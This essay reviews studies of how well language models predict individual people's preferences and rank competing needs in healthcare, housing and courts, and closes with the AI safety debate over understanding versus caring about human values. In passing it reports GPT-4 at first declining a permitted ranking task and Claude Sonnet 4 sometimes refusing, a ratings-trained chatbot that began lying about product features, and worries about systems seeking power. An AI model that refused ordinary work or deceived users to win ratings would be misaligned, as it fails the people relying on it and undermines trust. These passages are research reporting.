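All of these tests concern people in general, but a welfare office has to judge what a particular applicant needs. The best evidence that language models can make predictions about particular people comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI voice interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their childhood, work, family and opinions. A language model then received what each person had said and had to answer survey questions as that person would. The study first used GPT-4o, and the current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models.

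| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row matters because people do not answer consistently, and a simulation can't be expected to match a person's answers much better than the person does when asked again. Guessing the most common answer scores about 20 points below a person's own consistency. The best of these simulations closed two-thirds of that gap, while using demographic facts closed almost none of it.

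The simulations did much worse on economic games, in which people decided how to share or invest real money. The interviews and surveys did not help, and no version of the simulation came closer to people's choices than guessing the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that what people say about themselves in an interview may not show how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

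A second large study, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It used people's answers to more than 500 questions to build "digital twins", language models that imitate a specific person. It then put the same questions to each person and their twin in 19 new experiments, which measured 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms or willingness to share false news. Accuracy was measured by how close the twin's answer came to the person's, so a guess of 6 when the person said 5 on a seven-point scale counts as 83 percent accurate. The twins scored 74.8 percent, compared with 74.6 percent for a model given only demographic facts and 73.4 percent for one given no information about the person.

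The twins did a little better at telling people apart. The correlation between their answers and people's answers averaged 0.20, compared with about 0.15 for demographic facts alone. A correlation of 0 would mean that the twins gave no clue about who would score higher than whom, and 1 would mean that they matched the relative differences between people perfectly.

Both studies can be right. Much of the survey in Park's study asked about topics the interview had covered. The interviews directly contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten more. Peng's experiments put people in situations that the original 500 questions had mostly not covered, and Park's economic games also put people in unfamiliar situations. Current models seem able to use what a person has told them to predict his answers to related questions, but they seem poor at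 predicting what he will do in unfamiliar situations, which usually include serious illness and the loss of a home.

The twins' answers also showed more knowledge and better reasoning than those of the people they imitated, and tended to be more socially acceptable. A twin's answers might well indicate that the man with diabetes would keep all his clinic appointments, even if he misses some.

Language models sometimes fail to use the information they have about a person. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models were shown 20 of a person's choices about which patient should receive a kidney, then had to predict that person's other choices. The examples barely improved their predictions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices correctly predicted about 82 percent of the rest when people had to pick one patient, so a developer who needs to predict individuals' choices may do better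 with a conventional statistical model.

### Averages and individuals

Suppose 100 patients are in a coma, and 70 of them would want doctors to try to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, while 30 would not. A program trained on data from many similar patients estimates that 70 percent would want it, which is correct for the group. But its best answer for any single patient is yes, which is wrong for all 30 who would refuse. Data on a million more such patients would make the 70 percent estimate more certain but would not identify any of the 30.

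Now suppose the program has a record of which patients had told a doctor they dreaded being kept alive by machines. There are 40 of them, and 25 would refuse, compared with 5 of the other 60. If the program answers no for the first group and yes for the second, it is right 25 + 55 = 80 times. Personal information helps when it separates people who would answer the question differently, and most facts about a person do not. This is why a simulation given someone's age, race and politics did barely better than always guessing the most common answer.

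An average answer is easier to predict than one person's answer, but the average answer of Peng's twins still differed significantly from the human average on 105 of the 164 outcomes.

### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

The children of the man with advanced cancer have to work out what he would want. Doctors and ethicists usually ask a surrogate, often a relative, to decide as the patient would have decided. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a 2006 review of 16 studies that tested how well this works. In those studies, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates answered the same hypothetical questions, mostly about treatment to keep the patient alive. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's answer about 68 percent of the time. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that even close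 relatives rarely do better.

One reason surrogates err is that they project their own wishes. In a study cited in *Research Advance Directives*, 62.5 percent of surrogates gave answers that reflected what they themselves wanted for the patient. Discussing the patient's wishes in advance may not help much, according to *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls surrogates no more reliable than chance, which seems too harsh, since a coin flip would be right only half the time on yes-or-no questions. But in the example above, a program that answered yes for everybody would have done slightly better than real surrogates do.

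*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* tested three statistical models, not language models, on 1,811 people in Switzerland. One used demographic facts, another used data that hospitals probably hold already, and the third added more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted whether someone would want resuscitation better than that person's own partner did, and the best was right 70.6 percent of the time.

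Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports almost the same figure, about 70 percent, for GPT-4 and describes this as comparable to surrogates. The comparison is limited by the study design, which Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir describe in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*. The researchers used real patients' choices about cancer care to generate 50 synthetic patients, each with answers to 48 questions that traded survival against health and cost. GPT-4 saw some of a patient's answers and predicted others of the same kind. A daughter predicting her father's wishes has no such list of answers to work from. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, a related abstract by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, reports that the earlier success came with data in which patients' preferences were much alike, and that it remains unclear whether language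 models can make accurate predictions for individuals whose preferences differ.

Some ethicists would therefore train a language model on the patient's own emails, messages and records. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, thinks such a tool faces a dilemma. If the father once wrote that he never wanted to end up on a ventilator, his family can read the message themselves, and the model only adds guesswork. If he never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce a plausible answer, probably based on what people like him tend to want.

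The second half of the dilemma seems right, but the first half underestimates how much people write. Nobody can read twenty years of messages in one night at a hospital, so a system that found the five relevant ones for the family would be useful even if it predicted nothing. Defenders of personalised prediction also point to the burden on relatives. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* describes how stressful it is for surrogates to feel solely responsible for a decision that may end a life. A prediction might relieve some of that stress even if it were only as accurate as the surrogates.

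Predictors can do little about people who change their minds. A review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* found that about 30 percent of patients change their wishes about end-of-life care unpredictably. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained a prototype agent to speak for them by working through five medical scenarios, and nine revised at least one stated preference along the way. One participant cut the pain and cost they would accept from 5 to 1 after the fourth scenario. For people like this, the exercise may be more valuable than the agent, because they can learn what they think while they can still tell their families.

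A correct prediction would also show only what the father would have wanted, not whether he needs more morphine tonight. A nurse can judge that better by examining him than by reading his old emails.

### Whose needs models judge worse

Peng's twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views. This is worrying because poorer people are more likely to need the help that public offices ration.

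Park and colleagues checked for the same gap. When the models had only demographic facts, the difference in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups was 6.9 percentage points by education and 3.7 by income. With interviews and surveys, it fell to 2.7 and 2.6 points, which is no larger than the differences in how consistently the groups answered their own surveys. So the gap may come less from the models than from how little information they usually have about the person. But the interviews took two hours each, and an agency that automates its decisions to save money is unlikely to interview every applicant for that long.

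Existing medical records are a poor guide to what patients want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* points out that they often contain little information about the wishes of marginalised patients. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. Cultural differences and mistrust of hospitals each explain part of this gap. A system trained on these orders would predict that a Black patient probably wants to be resuscitated, but it could not distinguish a man who values every day of life from one who fears that doctors will give up on him too early. The second man might choose differently with a doctor he trusted.

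*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) tested GPT-4o with questions about the care of dying patients. A substantial proportion of its answers contained bias related to ethnicity, age or diagnosis, including on pain relief and access to care. The researchers designed the questions to provoke bias, so the proportion does not show how often bias occurs in ordinary use, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

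Most of the human subjects in these experiments were English speakers in rich countries. Park and colleagues interviewed people only in English and leave open whether their method works as well in other languages and cultures. Zhang and colleagues found that models' English answers lean secular, which is some reason to doubt that it does. A model that has learned about grief mainly from English text could misread a widow who describes her grief as a pain in the chest.

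Studies can easily overlook disability. Peng and colleagues compared groups using 14 demographic questions, which covered topics such as religion, household size and citizenship, but not disability. Their comparison would therefore not have shown whether digital twins were much less accurate for disabled people.

### What general progress implies

Language models have improved quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model's score rose from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Optimists reasonably expect models to get better at judging what people need as well.

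The tests behind such scores mostly have answers that someone can check, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. Developers can also train models on such problems by automatically rewarding right answers. Some judgments of need can be checked too. If a man with diabetes has a numb, discoloured foot, whether he needs urgent treatment is a medical question, and a model with more medical knowledge will answer it better. But people don't agree on whether his wish to be left alone should outweigh his need for treatment, so developers have no agreed answer to train a model on.

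*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* illustrates the problem of disagreement with the example of MedEthEx, an early system that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. MedEthEx needed one definite answer for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Ethicists also disagree about principles. Modern language models can learn both views, but developers still have to decide which answer to reward.

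When there is no agreed answer, it can be hard to tell whether a model has improved or only changed. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous moral dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, giving more weight to the total benefit and less to the rights of the person who would be harmed. Philosophers would disagree about whether that made the advice better or worse.

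The optimist's best reply is historical. Critics have repeatedly published a list of things that language models cannot do, only for the next generation of models to do them. It would be unwise to treat GPT-4o's biases or GPT-4's errors about cancer patients as facts about today's systems. Only a few of the results above have had a direct retest, however, and those give a mixed picture:

| Task | Older model | Newer model |
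|---|---|---|
| Predicting a person's survey answers (Park and colleagues) | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 is 3.5 to 4.5 points more accurate |
| Predicting choices in games with real money (Park and colleagues) | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 shows no consistent improvement |
| Reproducing the size of effects in psychology experiments, from interviews (Park and colleagues) | GPT-4o's effects are typically 3.3 times too large | Claude Opus 5.5's are typically 5.2 times too large |
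| Predicting answers in 19 new experiments (Peng and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are no better overall |

The gain in the first row may come largely from more consistent answers. GPT-4o's answers varied more from one run to the next, and once Park and colleagues corrected for this, the two models were indistinguishable on the survey. Consistency still makes a prediction better for the person it concerns. The emotional intelligence tests, the contest with the crisis volunteers and the comparisons with Appiah, which all gave favourable results, used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models would probably do at least as well, but higher scores would add little evidence about how well they judge what a person needs, because these tests mostly measure agreement with theorists or the approval of strangers.

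Park and colleagues' results suggest that interviewing people briefly can improve predictions more than waiting for better models. When they deleted a random four-fifths of each interview, leaving the equivalent of about 24 minutes, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted 67.1 percent of survey answers. That is nearly 7 points more than it predicted from demographic facts, and a bigger gain than came from switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5.

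## Do language models rank competing needs consistently?

A housing office with more applicants than flats has to rank them, and predicting how each applicant would answer a survey does not settle who should come first. A family's rank should not depend on when someone runs the program, and families in the same situation should rank close together.

### How a city decides who goes first

Institutions ration scarce goods by different rules. Medical triage often favours the patients who will gain most from treatment, while homelessness services in the United States favour the people in most danger. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) attribute such differences to each service's social and political history. More than a thousand North American communities have used the VI-SPDAT questionnaire to measure danger. Staff ask single adults where they usually sleep, whether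 anyone has attacked them since they became homeless, and about thirty other things, then add up points. Researchers have criticised the score for bias against some groups and for oversimplifying complicated needs, and it has since fallen out of favour.

Caseworkers also have discretion to depart from the score, and they answer to two standards that can conflict. Suppose a city has one open place in transitional housing, with a long stay and a caseworker's support, and can offer everyone else only an overnight shelter. A man who has slept outside for years has an 80 percent chance of becoming homeless again within two years if he gets the shelter, and 75 percent if he gets the place. For a young mother who has just lost her job, the figures are 45 and 15 percent. His risk is higher either way, but the place would cut hers by 30 percentage points and his by only 5. Federal guidelines often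 give priority to the most vulnerable, which favours the man, but funders judge caseworkers' agencies by how many households stay housed, which is a reason to choose the mother.

*Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2024) studied how caseworkers in St. Louis handled this conflict between 2007 and 2014, before the city had a formula. The researchers first looked for rules that could reproduce the caseworkers' choices from at most four questions about each household. The rules matched the actual choice for 9,481 of 12,546 households, and the researchers treated the other 3,065 cases as uses of discretion.

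Caseworkers mostly departed from the rules for less vulnerable households. In 688 cases they gave transitional housing to a household that the rules would have sent to a shelter, and these households stood to gain more from it than random groups of the same size. In 749 cases they chose a shelter when the rules called for transitional housing, and those households lost no more than a random group would have. The caseworkers had no risk estimates, so they seem to have recognised from experience who would benefit. But a statistical model estimated these gains, and a caseworker who chose the shelter because every other place was full would also have counted as using discretion.

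### Two runs, two different lists

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel and colleagues tested whether language models could do this ranking, using questionnaire answers from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people whom St. Louis had assessed between 2021 and 2024. Because the records were confidential, the researchers used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion, both small enough to run on their own computers.

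Models are unreliable when they have to rank hundreds of cases at once, so the researchers showed them two households at a time and asked which should get transitional housing. The models compared a random 40 percent of the possible pairs, about 97,000 for the families. An algorithm then combined the results into one list, giving more weight to wins over highly ranked households.

The researchers did this twice with each model. The table gives the correlation between the two lists, which would be 1 if the lists were in the same order.

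| | Llama, first run against second | DeepSeek, first run against second |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

DeepSeek ranked the same young people twice, using the same answers each time. Agreement between the two lists was only 0.03, so a person's place on the first barely predicted their place on the second.

The lists also had little to do with the city's own priorities. Their correlations with the VI-SPDAT score ranged from −0.20 to 0.22. All six of Llama's were negative, so it tended slightly to rank households lower if the city considered them more vulnerable. The researchers found little overlap between runs in the answers that most influenced the lists. In one of Llama's lists of families, "couch-hopping" raised a household's position a great deal while "couch-surfing" slightly lowered it, although both phrases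 describe the same situation. Perhaps very few families gave either answer. Missing answers also affected the lists, which is worrying if people skip a question about abuse because they are afraid to answer it.

### Predicting who got help

A model's ranking might differ from the official score because the ranking reflects what caseworkers notice. To test this, the researchers checked how well each list predicted which households went on to receive intensive housing help. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUC*), which is the chance that a list places a randomly chosen household that got the help above a randomly chosen one that didn't. Random ordering scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect list scores 1.

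Of the 325 single adults, 68 got intensive help. The VI-SPDAT score had an AUC of 0.69, and a second official score, based on medical frailty, had an AUC of 0.60. Llama's two lists both scored 0.62, and DeepSeek's scored 0.52 and 0.51. With so few recipients, these figures are uncertain, and the plausible ranges for the VI-SPDAT and Llama overlap. For families and young people, every list was close to chance, including both official ones. Whether a household gets help depends heavily on which homes are empty that week, which no questionnaire records.

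The older caseworker decisions were much easier to predict. When *Discretionary Trees* replaced its short rules with a more complex program, the program's AUC was about 0.95 for emergency shelter and 0.94 for transitional housing. The paper concludes that caseworkers were consistent. The comparison favors the caseworkers, because the program learned from thousands of their decisions and the language models were given none. Still, the result shows that human discretion can follow a pattern even when nobody has written it down.

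Past decisions are also a doubtful standard, because if the score and the caseworkers were both biased, a model that disagreed with them might be right. This would not justify DeepSeek's lists of young people, since two nearly unrelated orderings of the same people cannot both be good.

### Larger models and lay people

In a separate test, *Street-Level AI* compared eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, with 458 online workers from an earlier experiment. The test used ten pairs of household profiles that were already public, so the researchers could also send them to larger commercial models. GPT-4 at first declined to choose, responding that it was not qualified, and the researchers kept asking until it did.

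When the models were given only the households' details, they behaved much as the lay people had. They sometimes favoured the household at higher risk and sometimes the one at lower risk, with no clear principle. But when a model was given the same pair ten times, it usually made the same choice. The small models' lists may therefore have been unstable partly because the models were small, although ten tidy profiles are an easier test than hundreds of long questionnaires.

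When the models saw only the predicted risks of returning to homelessness, each followed a clear principle. Seven of the eight gave transitional housing to the household at lower risk, and GPT-3.5 favoured the one at higher risk. Most would have helped the young mother before the man on the street. This choice is defensible, but it contradicts the rule that American homelessness services are supposed to follow. Nobody had told the models about that rule, and an office that also left it out when asking a model whom to help could change its policy without noticing.

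### Contradictions within a list

An office can check whether a single run is consistent with itself before comparing two runs. Suppose a model ranks household B above C, C above E, and E above B. Kendall and Babington Smith, who studied the reliability of judges in 1940, called this a *circular triad*. The votes of the clinic's three groups of patients formed the same kind of circle, but here it comes from one model's rankings.

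Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, revive their measure, the *coefficient of consistency*, written ζ (zeta). If *n* households have all faced one another, and household *i* won *s*ᵢ of its comparisons, then

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{s_i}{2}, \qquad \zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

where *T* is the number of circular triads and *T*max is the largest number possible. For an odd number of households, *T*max is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24.

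Suppose five households, A to E, win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. They form ten groups of three. A group is non-circular exactly when one household beats both of the others, so we can count the non-circular groups by counting the pairs of households that each household beats. A beats four households, which form six pairs. B and C each beat two, which form one pair each. D and E each beat only one, so they add no pairs. Eight groups are therefore non-circular, and the other two are circular. Five households can have at most five circular groups, so ζ is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6.

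The following results would produce those totals:

- A beats everyone.
- B beats C and D.
- C beats D and E.
- D beats E.
- E beats B.

The two circles are B, C, E and B, D, E. Both depend on E's win over B, and reversing that one judgment would give the consistent order A, B, C, D, E. An office could look for judgments like this one and ask a caseworker to review them.

A program that makes no circular comparisons within a run can still be unreliable, because its list may change from one run to the next. If it shuffles the households every morning and answers every comparison from that day's order, it never contradicts itself within a day, but its Monday and Tuesday lists are unrelated. Another program might make the same circular comparisons every day and so produce the same list every time, although no single order fits all its comparisons. An office therefore needs to measure agreement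 between runs as well as circularity within them. The follow-up study uses *Kendall's τ* (tau), the share of pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.9 means the lists agree on 95 percent of pairs.

### The follow-up found much steadier lists

Pokharel and colleagues applied both measures to the same St. Louis records and to 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and only Llama had also taken part in the first study. These are some of the results:

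| | Young people: ζ | Young people: τ | Families: ζ | Families: τ | Emergency patients: ζ | Emergency patients: τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Qwen | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

If coin flips decided every comparison among hundreds of households, about a quarter of all groups of three would be circular and ζ would be near 0. The figures in the table mean that roughly 2 to 5 percent of groups were circular.

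No model came first on both measures. Llama's answers contradicted each other least within a run, while Qwen's lists agreed most closely between runs. Qwen's lead was clear for families, but for young people and emergency patients it was less than 0.002, which is too small to guide a choice of model.

The rise since the first study is more striking. Llama's two lists of young people correlated at only 0.20 in the first study, but in the second they put about 96 percent of pairs in the same order. The studies used different correlation measures, but that cannot account for a gap of this size. *Can LLMs Rank?* does not explain the change, though the two studies gave the models very different instructions. The first asked which household to prioritise and allowed no explanation. The second defined vulnerability, asked for a short reason, permitted ties and used a setting that makes a model's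 output less random. The researchers had repeatedly revised these instructions to improve consistency. They also found that a model's stated decision sometimes contradicted its explanation, so they had a second model read each answer and extract the final choice.

Better instructions probably account for much of the improvement. This helps reliability, but it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the instructions. The new instructions defined the more vulnerable household as the one more likely to need homeless services again within two years even after receiving help. That definition puts the man who has slept outside for years ahead of the young mother, and it can rank a household highly precisely because help is unlikely to work. A council may or may not want that rule, but it should know that a sentence in the prompt determines who gets priority.

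Rankings are also more stable when there are more applicants, because each household takes part in more comparisons and errors average out. In the researchers' simulations, with ζ fixed at 0.5, agreement between runs rose from about 0.55 for 20 cases to 0.79 for 100. So a model that gives a large city stable lists could give a small town with 30 applicants much less stable ones. More comparisons will help if the judgments are coherent but few, though they will not remove contradictions in the judgments themselves.

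Contradictions do little harm if they are confined to households in nearly equal need. The researchers argue that these are not, but their evidence doesn't show it. They use a standard model in which mistakes happen mainly between close neighbours and each new household extends the scale, so circles become rarer as the pool grows. In the real data, the share of circles stayed about the same across smaller and larger subsets of households. But a random subset will on average contain the same share of circles as the full set, whatever causes them, so this result was bound to appear. The researchers could test their claim directly by measuring how far apart the households in each circle are on the final list.

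### Tests on newer models

Both ranking studies used models much less capable than the best available, because hospitals and housing agencies need special arrangements to send confidential records to an outside company's servers. Evidence about stronger models comes mostly from other tasks and is mixed.

Emergency triage is in some ways the easiest case because nurses already share a standard, which in the United States is commonly the Emergency Severity Index. It runs from level 1, for a patient who needs immediate life-saving treatment, to level 5, for one who needs little more than a prescription. But the facts emerge gradually. A man may come in about a sprained wrist and mention only later that he fell because he blacked out. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) finds that models fix on the first complaint and do not properly account for later information.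 A model with this fault could give the man the same low priority on every run, so checking whether runs agree would not reveal the fault.

Such a test also wouldn't show whether a model treats patients with the same symptoms alike. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tests this by giving Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini the same description of a two-week headache with blurred vision and varying only the patient's circumstances, such as the ZIP code. Those symptoms call for urgent assessment wherever the patient lives. The study repeats each version many times, because a single answer could differ by chance, and counts how often each model recommends the emergency room.

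*Street-Level AI* describes two published studies of how language models rank patients for organs, one on kidneys and one on livers. In the kidney study, small changes to the input changed which demographic groups the rankings favoured. Neither study compared a model's priorities with those of an established allocation system, and a transplant service would need that comparison before using a model.

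Models for courts show some of the same instability. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found modest gains in fairness over human judgment, but also significant differences between models and between runs of the same model. Some models, especially Claude Sonnet 4, occasionally refused to answer. The near-random lists of 2025 were probably due more to small models and instructions that lacked detail than to language models in general. Even so, an office that switches models may also change its priorities.

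### Following the rule or responding to the person

When the law is clear, recent models can be more consistent than judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Four versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Rewording the instructions did not make the model act more like a judge.

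Posner and Saran then ran a second experiment with GPT-5 and 61 federal judges. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, it concerned a passenger hurt in a traffic accident while a friend was giving him a lift. The researchers varied the location, the sympathy the parties attracted, and whether the law took the form of a firm rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally made errors of fact or law, as Posner said in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

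Posner does not think this makes the model the better judge. Students also apply the law rigidly, and he asked his audience whether they would want students as judges. The bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes the first paper's fuller argument that human judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because they can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result.

The argument depends on the judges' departures being improvements, which the experiment did not test. Thirty-one judges is also a small group to divide among four versions of a case. And sympathy is not always a response to need. A housing officer might bend the rules because a child is wheezing, or because an applicant is polite and well dressed. A model that ignores sympathy might be ignoring the child's illness, the applicant's manners, or both, and these experiments cannot show which.

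Models are also sometimes influenced by their view of the person. The study of judicial biases found a heightened "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to regard people as more moral because someone has wronged them. This could distort a housing list, because a woman fleeing violence should have priority on the basis of the danger she is in, regardless of her character.

Flexible standards may be harder for models than firm rules. Courts often have to decide whether someone acted reasonably, which depends on the circumstances. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, found that chatbots' answers to such questions varied less than people's, and that chatbots occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Housing law uses many similar standards. A flat may be "suitable" for most families of four but not for one whose son cannot sleep near traffic,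 and a system that judged suitability by counting bedrooms would give consistent answers but miss the son's need.

### When the shared standard is wrong

A points system like the VI-SPDAT never produces a circular triad, because a household with nine points always ranks above one with seven. Apart from ties, it also produces the same ranking every time. It would score nearly perfectly on both of the follow-up study's measures, yet researchers found it biased and communities stopped using it. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot detect perfectly consistent bias.

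They defend consistency as a matter of fair procedure. If a household's place depends on how an algorithm happened to resolve a model's contradictions, nobody can give the household a reason for it. That seems right, even when the average result is good. But consistency across a whole country can also make mistakes harder to escape. Suppose every housing office wrongly turns away one in ten families with an unusual need. If the offices make their mistakes independently, such a family has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being turned away by all three offices it applies to. If all three use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 1 in 10.

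On the other hand, a consistent mistake is easier to find. Because the hospital algorithm scored every patient by predicted cost, Obermeyer and colleagues could find the source of its bias and reduce it for everyone at once. Nobody could have corrected DeepSeek's first two lists of young people that way, because the lists had almost no standard in common. So a consistent system with a bad standard may do more harm than an erratic one until someone checks it, and less afterwards. How much harm it does depends largely on whether anyone follows up the families near the bottom of the list.

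## Does knowing what people need lead to helping them?

A housing program might correctly rank a woman fleeing violence as most in need every time it runs and still not help her. If the office also lets it make offers, the program might offer the flat to somebody else because an official worded that day's instructions differently. Or it might email her the offer when the man she left still reads her messages, so the help never reaches her.

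Writers on AI safety have argued for years about whether a system that understands human values will act on them. Health researchers have recently begun to test whether a model's knowledge reaches patients.

### The dispute over understanding and caring

Before language models, people who worried about advanced AI often explained the danger with stories about wishes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined someone who wants his mother out of a burning building but wishes only for her to be further from its centre. A genie could grant the wish by throwing her out. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. In both stories, the wish leaves out most of what the person values.

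Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that GPT-4 had made part of this problem easier. An assistant can fail someone because her instructions do not capture what she means, or because it does not aim to follow them. Barnett argued that MIRI's writers had expected both problems to be hard, but that GPT-4 generally did what people meant and gave sensible answers when asked whether an outcome was good or bad. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about people, but he thought developers would soon be able to use such answers as a standard for other systems, about as reliable as an average person's judgment.

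In the comments under Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to predict what people approve of. He thinks the complexity of human wishes matters because developers have to build all of it into the system's goals, and a system could predict human approval perfectly without having it as a goal.

Another reply in the thread, *Why would we expect the first thing to be so hard*, gives a reason why a system might know what people need without aiming to help them. It argues that contact with reality corrects a system's false beliefs but not its wrong preferences. For example, a system that believes insulin raises blood sugar will make bad predictions, and training will correct it. But a system that is indifferent to whether the patient lives can be just as accurate about insulin.

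Critics also doubted that a source of good answers helps much. One noted that a developer could always have told a system to phone a random stranger and ask what is good, which nobody regards as a solution. Others answered that a stranger is slow to consult and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system and have access to all the system's information. This is a fair reply about the quality of the advice, but the system would still have to follow that advice.

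*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that language models learn knowledge and values together from the same text, so the two are not separate as this dispute assumes. On this view, the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that intelligence and goals are independent and that a very intelligent system could therefore pursue almost any goal, does not apply to language models. No computer could evaluate every possible answer to a question, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{2000}$ answers of 500 words. A language model instead chooses each next word for its plausibility, which depends partly on what people find acceptable. Heylighen thinks a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh.

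All three views are compatible with today's models answering most moral questions sensibly, so those answers can't show which view is right. The views differ on how AI systems will act. Barnett expects systems to keep doing what people mean, with misreadings like the broom's being rare. Yudkowsky's view implies that we can learn little from good answers about what a much more capable system will do if its aims differ from ours. Heylighen expects no hidden aims, because he thinks a language model's goals come from its users. He thinks the remaining difficulty is getting models to apply the values they have learned.

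Heylighen's argument is stronger for a model trained only to continue ordinary text than for one that developers later rewarded for results. Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings. It had presumably learned from text that lying to customers is wrong, but it began claiming that televisions had features they lacked.

Vojta Kovarik, another commenter on Barnett's post, puts the disagreement in testable terms. He accepts that current models care about users' preferences, but asks whether they will still do so in unfamiliar situations and under much stronger pressure to achieve a goal. He would become more optimistic if developers could build a model that nobody could talk out of its safeguards, without relying on separate filters.

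How much this matters to a housing office depends on what the office lets the system do. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that systems with motives unlike ours might be reliable enough for real use, but calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to keep smarter-than-human systems from seeking power over people. A program that drafts letters for an official to sign has little power to misuse. The office's managers mostly need to know whether the program acts in line with the values it states, which researchers have begun to measure.

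### Stated values and chosen actions

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 Reddit posts from people seeking advice about work, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. For each post, language models wrote possible actions that expressed ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The researchers turned these into four-option multiple-choice questions. For instance, someone with several job offers might have to choose between the safest, the most prestigious and the one nearest his sick father.

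Ten language models answered the questions and filled in a standard questionnaire about the same ten values. Fifty-five Americans did both tasks with a smaller set of questions, and the results include only the 47 who passed attention checks.

The correlation between stated values and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each comparison involves only ten values, so the difference means little, and the gap between values and choices looks much the same in the models as in people. Such a gap isn't necessarily hypocrisy, since someone can value security highly in general and still advise a bored 25-year-old to take a risk.

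The main difference between the models and people was that the models were more alike. Every pair of models made nearly identical choices, with correlations of at least 0.99, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models' average choices also matched the human average almost perfectly. A model's advice may therefore suit people on average, but someone with unusual priorities is unlikely to get a different perspective by trying another model. Telling a model which value to follow works fairly well. Four of the models picked the right action 88.7 percent of the time when told this, and slightly less often when asked to play a person who held that value.

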